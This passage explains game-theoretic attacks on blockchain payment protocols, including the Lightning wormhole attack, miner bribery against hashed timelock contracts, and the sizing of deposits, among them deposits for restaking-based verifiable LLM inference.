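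3. Edward shows Dave the secret and collects 10. Dave shows it to Carol and collects 11, Carol collects 12 from Bob, and Bob collects 13 from Alice.

No relay gains by being the only one to stop. A relay who stops before the secret arrives loses the fee, and one who stops afterwards has paid the next person without collecting from the previous one.

Two relays can do better together. In the wormhole attack, Dave gets the secret from Edward but doesn't show it to Carol. He lets her believe that the payment has failed, and they cancel their contract. Meanwhile, he passes the secret to Bob, who collects 13 from Alice. Carol, who also has nothing to show Bob, cancels her contract with him. The result for each person is:

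| | Everyone follows the rules | Wormhole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | −13 | −13 |
| Bob | 1 | 13 |
| Carol | 1 | 0 |
| Dave | 1 | −10 |
| Edward | 10 | 10 |

Bob and Dave together earn 3 instead of 2. If Bob gives Dave 11.5, each ends up with 1.5. They don't need to trust each other if one person runs both relays.

Malavolta, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues discovered the attack and described it in *Anonymous Multi-Hop Locks for Blockchain Scalability and Interoperability*. Carol can't detect it, because payments often fail for innocent reasons, such as a relay being offline or short of money. She also can't use the 11 she locked until the contract is canceled or expires. Alice and Edward have no reason to complain, since the payment arrived at the agreed price.

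Earlier security proofs missed the wormhole attack because of the method they used. Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, explain that cryptographers usually prove a protocol secure by comparing it with an ideal version, which has to allow everything that participants of the real protocol could do, rational or not. A faithful model of Lightning therefore allows the wormhole attack, and the proof succeeds. The attack appears as a flaw only when the analyst tests for collusion resilience by asking whether two participants could gain together. CheckMate later automated this test.

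*A Survey of Layer-Two Blockchain Protocols* (2022) says the attack works because the same secret unlocks every contract on the path and each contract can be unlocked independently of the others. Malavolta and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond Lightning. In any payment protocol where users talk only to their neighbors and messages make one pass along the path and one pass back, there is at least one path where the attack works.

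Their solution adds a round of messages at the start, in which Alice sends each relay its own secret data. Every contract then has a different key, and Bob can work out his only from the key that Carol reveals to him. Dave's key is useless to Bob, so Bob and Dave need Carol. Alice could still help them bypass Carol, but she would be stealing from herself. Lightning's developers acknowledged the problem and implemented and tested the new method.

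### Bribing miners until the deadline passes

People also use hashed timelock contracts outside Lightning, for example to swap coins between two blockchains. In the simplest version, Bob locks 100 for Alice. She can collect the money by publishing a transaction that contains the secret. If she hasn't done so by the deadline, Bob can take the money back. If she publishes the secret in time, Bob is supposed to do nothing.

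But Alice's transaction has no effect until a miner adds it to a block, and Bob can pay miners to wait. He publishes a transaction that returns the money to him after the deadline and offers an unusually high fee. Let f be the fee for an ordinary transaction, f_a the fee that Alice offers and f_b the fee that Bob offers. Consider a miner with a share λ of the computing power:

- If the miner adds Alice's transaction now, they earn f_a − f more than with an ordinary transaction. But Bob's transaction becomes worthless.
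- If everyone waits, the miner has a chance λ of creating the block at the deadline, and would then earn f_b − f more than usual.

Waiting is therefore better if λ(f_b − f) > f_a − f, which means

f_b > (f_a − f)/λ + f.

Small miners are the hardest to persuade, because each is unlikely to collect Bob's fee. If the smallest miner has 1% of the computing power, the ordinary fee is 1, and Alice offers 2, Bob must offer more than 101.

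*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) proves that if Bob's offer exceeds this bound for the smallest miner, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for all miners to ignore Alice's transaction until the deadline. A later deadline doesn't help her, because each miner expects the others to keep waiting. The paper identifies a Lightning channel on Bitcoin where a bribe of about $2 could have won more than $25,000. Alice can prevent the attack by offering a higher fee, but it has to be about 1% of the amount in the contract. For that channel, the fee would have been roughly $270, more than 10,000 times the ordinary one.

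The contract's designers had assumed that miners would add Alice's transaction, but the attack relies on every miner looking ahead. A myopic miner, who always picks the transaction with the highest fee available now, will add Alice's transaction as soon as they create a block. If myopic miners have just 5% of the computing power and the deadline is 100 blocks away, the chance that none of them creates a block before then is about 0.6%. For this reason, a participant on the bitcoin-dev mailing list concluded in 2020 that the attack was unlikely to succeed and that Bob would have to offer a very large bribe to make up for the risk.

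Tsabary and colleagues agree that Bob's bribe has to grow exponentially with the length of the deadline if some miners are myopic. At the time, standard Bitcoin software did little to maximize miners' income. But the researchers made it accept such bribes with only 150 lines of code, and they expected miners to care more about fees as their other income shrinks. Their figures measure how exposed these contracts were to the attack, not how much anyone stole.

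### Punishing bribery, and bribery in reverse

Tsabary and colleagues also proposed a contract, MAD-HTLC (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction), that gives miners a reason to punish Bob. Bob must reveal a secret of his own to get his money back, and anyone who knows both his secret and Alice's can take the money. If Alice has published her secret and Bob asks for a refund anyway, miners see both secrets, and whoever creates the next block can take all 100 instead of accepting a bribe.

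Bob now has nothing to gain by asking for a refund, but he could still do it out of spite because he would lose nothing, just as Alice could keep the key in Syverson's protocol. Bob therefore also puts down a deposit, say 20. He gets it back after the deadline, unless a miner who knows both secrets takes it first.

The protection fails if miners do more than choose among published transactions. Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *He-HTLC*, noticed that Bob and the miners together get 120 if they cheat Alice, while Bob gets back only his 20 if he is honest. A miner can therefore offer Bob 21 for his secret. Leaving aside fees, the outcomes are:

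| | Alice | Bob | Miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rules | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Bob asks for a refund | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| A miner buys Bob's secret for 21 | 0 | 21 | 99 |

The miner and Bob now face the same problem as two people signing a contract, since whoever goes first can be cheated. They can solve it without a trusted third party because a miner doesn't have to see a transaction to put it in a block. A hash of the transaction is enough:

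1. Bob prepares the transaction that gives the 100 to the miner. He sends the miner only its hash, with a proof that the hidden transaction is correct.
2. The miner creates a block that contains this hash and a payment of 21 to Bob, and shows it to him.
3. Bob publishes the block together with the hidden transaction. The block is not valid without the transaction, so either both get what they want or neither does.

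The miner can be sure of getting only the 100 in this way. Once the block is public, everybody knows both secrets, and Bob's deposit of 20 goes to whichever miner creates the block at the deadline. If the bribing miner has a share λ of the computing power, the attack pays as long as 100 + 20λ is more than the bribe of slightly over 20. In general, the attack pays if

deposit in the contract > (1 − λ) × Bob's deposit.

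A much larger deposit from Bob would prevent this attack, but not a second version of it. Bob bribes miners to delay Alice's transaction until the deadline. One miner then takes the 100 and Bob's deposit in the same block and pays Bob back a little more than his deposit. The size of the deposit therefore doesn't matter, and together the two of them gain almost 100, minus the cost of the delay.

Tsabary and colleagues explicitly assumed in their proof that Bob would not collude with any miner, because they expected collusion to cost much more than a simple bribe. That assumption failed. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that in 2021, miners with 99.9% of Ethereum's computing power were already earning extra money from private services that deliver transactions to them directly. Adding a market for Bob's secret would not be a big change.

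Their own contract, He-HTLC, limits what miners can gain and makes Bob wait:

- If Alice reveals her secret in time, she gets 100 and Bob gets his 20 back.
- If she doesn't, Bob reveals his secret after the deadline. He gets all 120, but only after a further waiting period.
- If both secrets are public during the waiting period, any miner can take 20, and the contract destroys the other 100.

A miner can no longer buy Bob's secret, because the miner would get 20 and Bob wants more than 20 for it. Bob can still try to bribe miners to ignore Alice, but now he has to stop every miner who creates a block in the waiting period from taking the 20. If there are seven different miners, he has to pay them more than 140 in total, while the contract holds only 120. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a blog on which the designers explain the contract, gives the general condition for κ different miners:

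Bob's deposit > deposit in the contract / (κ − 1).

With seven miners, Bob's deposit has to be more than 16.7. A longer waiting period brings in more miners and allows a smaller deposit. Bob's deposit also can't be larger than the amount in the contract, or Alice and a miner could gain by attacking him.

The condition requires an estimate of how many separate miners will create blocks during the waiting period. If two of the seven miners secretly belong to the same owner, Bob has one fewer person to bribe. Continuing work on these contracts includes *4-Swap* (2025), a design for swaps between blockchains that aims to prevent both bribery and the pointless locking of the other side's money.

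### How large a deposit has to be

If Bob acts alone in MAD-HTLC, a deposit of 20 is enough to stop him from asking for a refund that would otherwise win him 100. The deposit works because he can't cheat without revealing his secret, which is all the evidence a miner needs. Cheating is usually harder to detect.

Suppose a cheat gains g if nobody notices. With probability p, somebody does notice, and the cheat gets nothing and loses a deposit S. Cheating then gives (1 − p)g − pS on average. An honest participant gets 0, so cheating doesn't pay if

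S ≥ (1 − p)g/p.

With g = 10 and p = 0.05, the deposit has to be at least 0.95 × 10 / 0.05 = 190. The required deposit depends heavily on how often cheats get caught:

| Probability of detection | Deposit needed to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 5% | 190 |
| 1% | 990 |

If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, the condition becomes S ≥ g/p, which is 200 in the example.

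A program can take the deposit automatically, which makes the punishment credible, but it needs proof of the violation. Deposits work well in Lightning because a user who publishes an outdated division of a channel's funds leaves a signed record. Carol can't prove that the wormhole attack took place, and selfish miners can publish their blocks under many identities. In both cases p is close to 0, and the formula gives a deposit so large that no honest participant would lock it up. The repairs for these two attacks therefore change the rules instead of adding a penalty.

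### When one deposit covers many rounds

The formula covers a single decision. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when the same deposit covers many decisions. In the services it examines, providers run large language models for customers and can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the customer paid for. To discourage this, providers put down a deposit, and the service reruns a random sample of the queries to check the answers. "Restaking" means that the deposited money already secures the Ethereum blockchain.

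Providers are paid before any check, so a provider that cheats keeps the savings even when caught. Most services also take only part of the deposit as a penalty. Suppose a provider saves 10 by cheating, checks catch 5% of cheating, and a provider loses half its deposit each time it is caught. With a deposit of 400, cheating once loses the provider 0.05 × 200 = 10 on average. This equals the saving, so the deposit passes the one-round test.

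Now suppose the provider cheats in every round. After the first detection, only 200 is left, so cheating costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 per round on average. After the second, it costs 2.50. Cheating still saves 10 each round, so the provider breaks even until the first detection and profits after it. A provider who plans ahead will therefore cheat from the start.

To find the deposit that prevents this, let α be the share of the deposit that each detection costs, and δ the probability that the provider is still in business in the next round:

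1. A provider who always cheats saves g in every round, which adds up to g/(1 − δ) on average.
2. The deposit shrinks by a factor of 1 − pα per round on average, so the expected penalties add up to pαS/(1 − δ(1 − pα)).
3. Cheating all the time doesn't pay if the penalties are at least as large as the savings, which gives

pαS ≥ g(1 + δpα/(1 − δ)).

The one-round condition is pαS ≥ g, so the part in brackets is the price of repetition. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1. In the example:

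| Chance of staying in business for another round | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| One round only | 400 |
| 90% | 490 |
| 95% | 590 |
| 98% | 890 |
| 99% | 1,390 |

Reliable providers with long-term plans, whom customers would normally trust most, need the largest deposits.

These amounts are only a minimum. A provider who starts with 590 has 295 left after one detection, and cheating is profitable from then on, so honesty is still not subgame-perfect. The simplest remedy is to take the whole deposit at the first detection. Shang and colleagues show that the one-round condition is then sufficient, because a provider caught cheating has no reduced deposit to continue with. However, a single false alarm would cost an honest provider the whole deposit. Alternatively, a service could take half and require the provider to top up the deposit before continuing, so that a second detection costs as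 much as the first. Expelling providers whose deposit falls below a minimum makes little difference, according to Shang and colleagues, because it takes many detections to reach that minimum.

The paper applies its model to three services, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn. All three pass the one-round test, but a provider who always cheats would earn between 1.5% and 8% more than an honest one. These figures are calculated from estimated costs and are not evidence that anyone has cheated. The calculations assume that δ is between 0.92 and 0.98 per day, but the paper also estimates that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. The real incentive to cheat may therefore be larger.

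Shang and colleagues propose checking providers more often if they have failed checks before, punishing them according to their record, and releasing deposits only gradually. In their simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. They prove that sufficiently patient providers do better by being honest than by cheating at a constant rate. The proof does not cover a provider who behaves well until their record is clean and then cheats.

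A provider can also defeat a deposit within a single round by cheating many customers before the penalty takes effect, because the deposit can be lost only once. Suppose the service settles accounts once a day and takes the whole deposit at the first detection. A deposit of 200 deters a provider from cheating one customer to save 10, but a provider who cheats 100 customers on the same day saves 1,000 and loses at most 200. The designer therefore has to compare the deposit with the total a participant could gain before the penalty takes effect, not with the gain from one cheat.

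### Payments from outside

All these calculations assume that the designer knows what cheating is worth. An outsider can change this by paying a participant to cheat, as Bob pays miners to ignore Alice, and as Qubic paid people to mine Monero for its pool. If the outsider pays a bribe b in advance, whether or not anyone notices the cheating, the deposit from the first formula has to satisfy

S ≥ ((1 − p)g + b)/p.

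With g = 10 and p = 0.05, every additional euro of bribe requires 20 more in the deposit. A deposit of 190 is exactly enough to deter cheating without a bribe, so a one-cent bribe defeats it. With a deposit of 400, the bribe must exceed 10.50. The protocol's security therefore depends on how much a cheat expects to lose, which can be a small fraction of the deposit.

The outsider's budget depends on what they gain if the protocol fails, which may have nothing to do with the payoffs inside it. The outsider might be a competitor or someone betting that the currency's price will fall. The 2018 analysis of Bitcoin by rational protocol design likewise left out double spending. If an outsider would pay up to 1,000 to make the protocol fail, the deposit in the example has to be at least 20,190, more than a hundred times the original 190. Better detection is usually the cheaper defense. If checks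 caught half of all cheats instead of one in twenty, a deposit of 2,010 would be enough against the same bribe.
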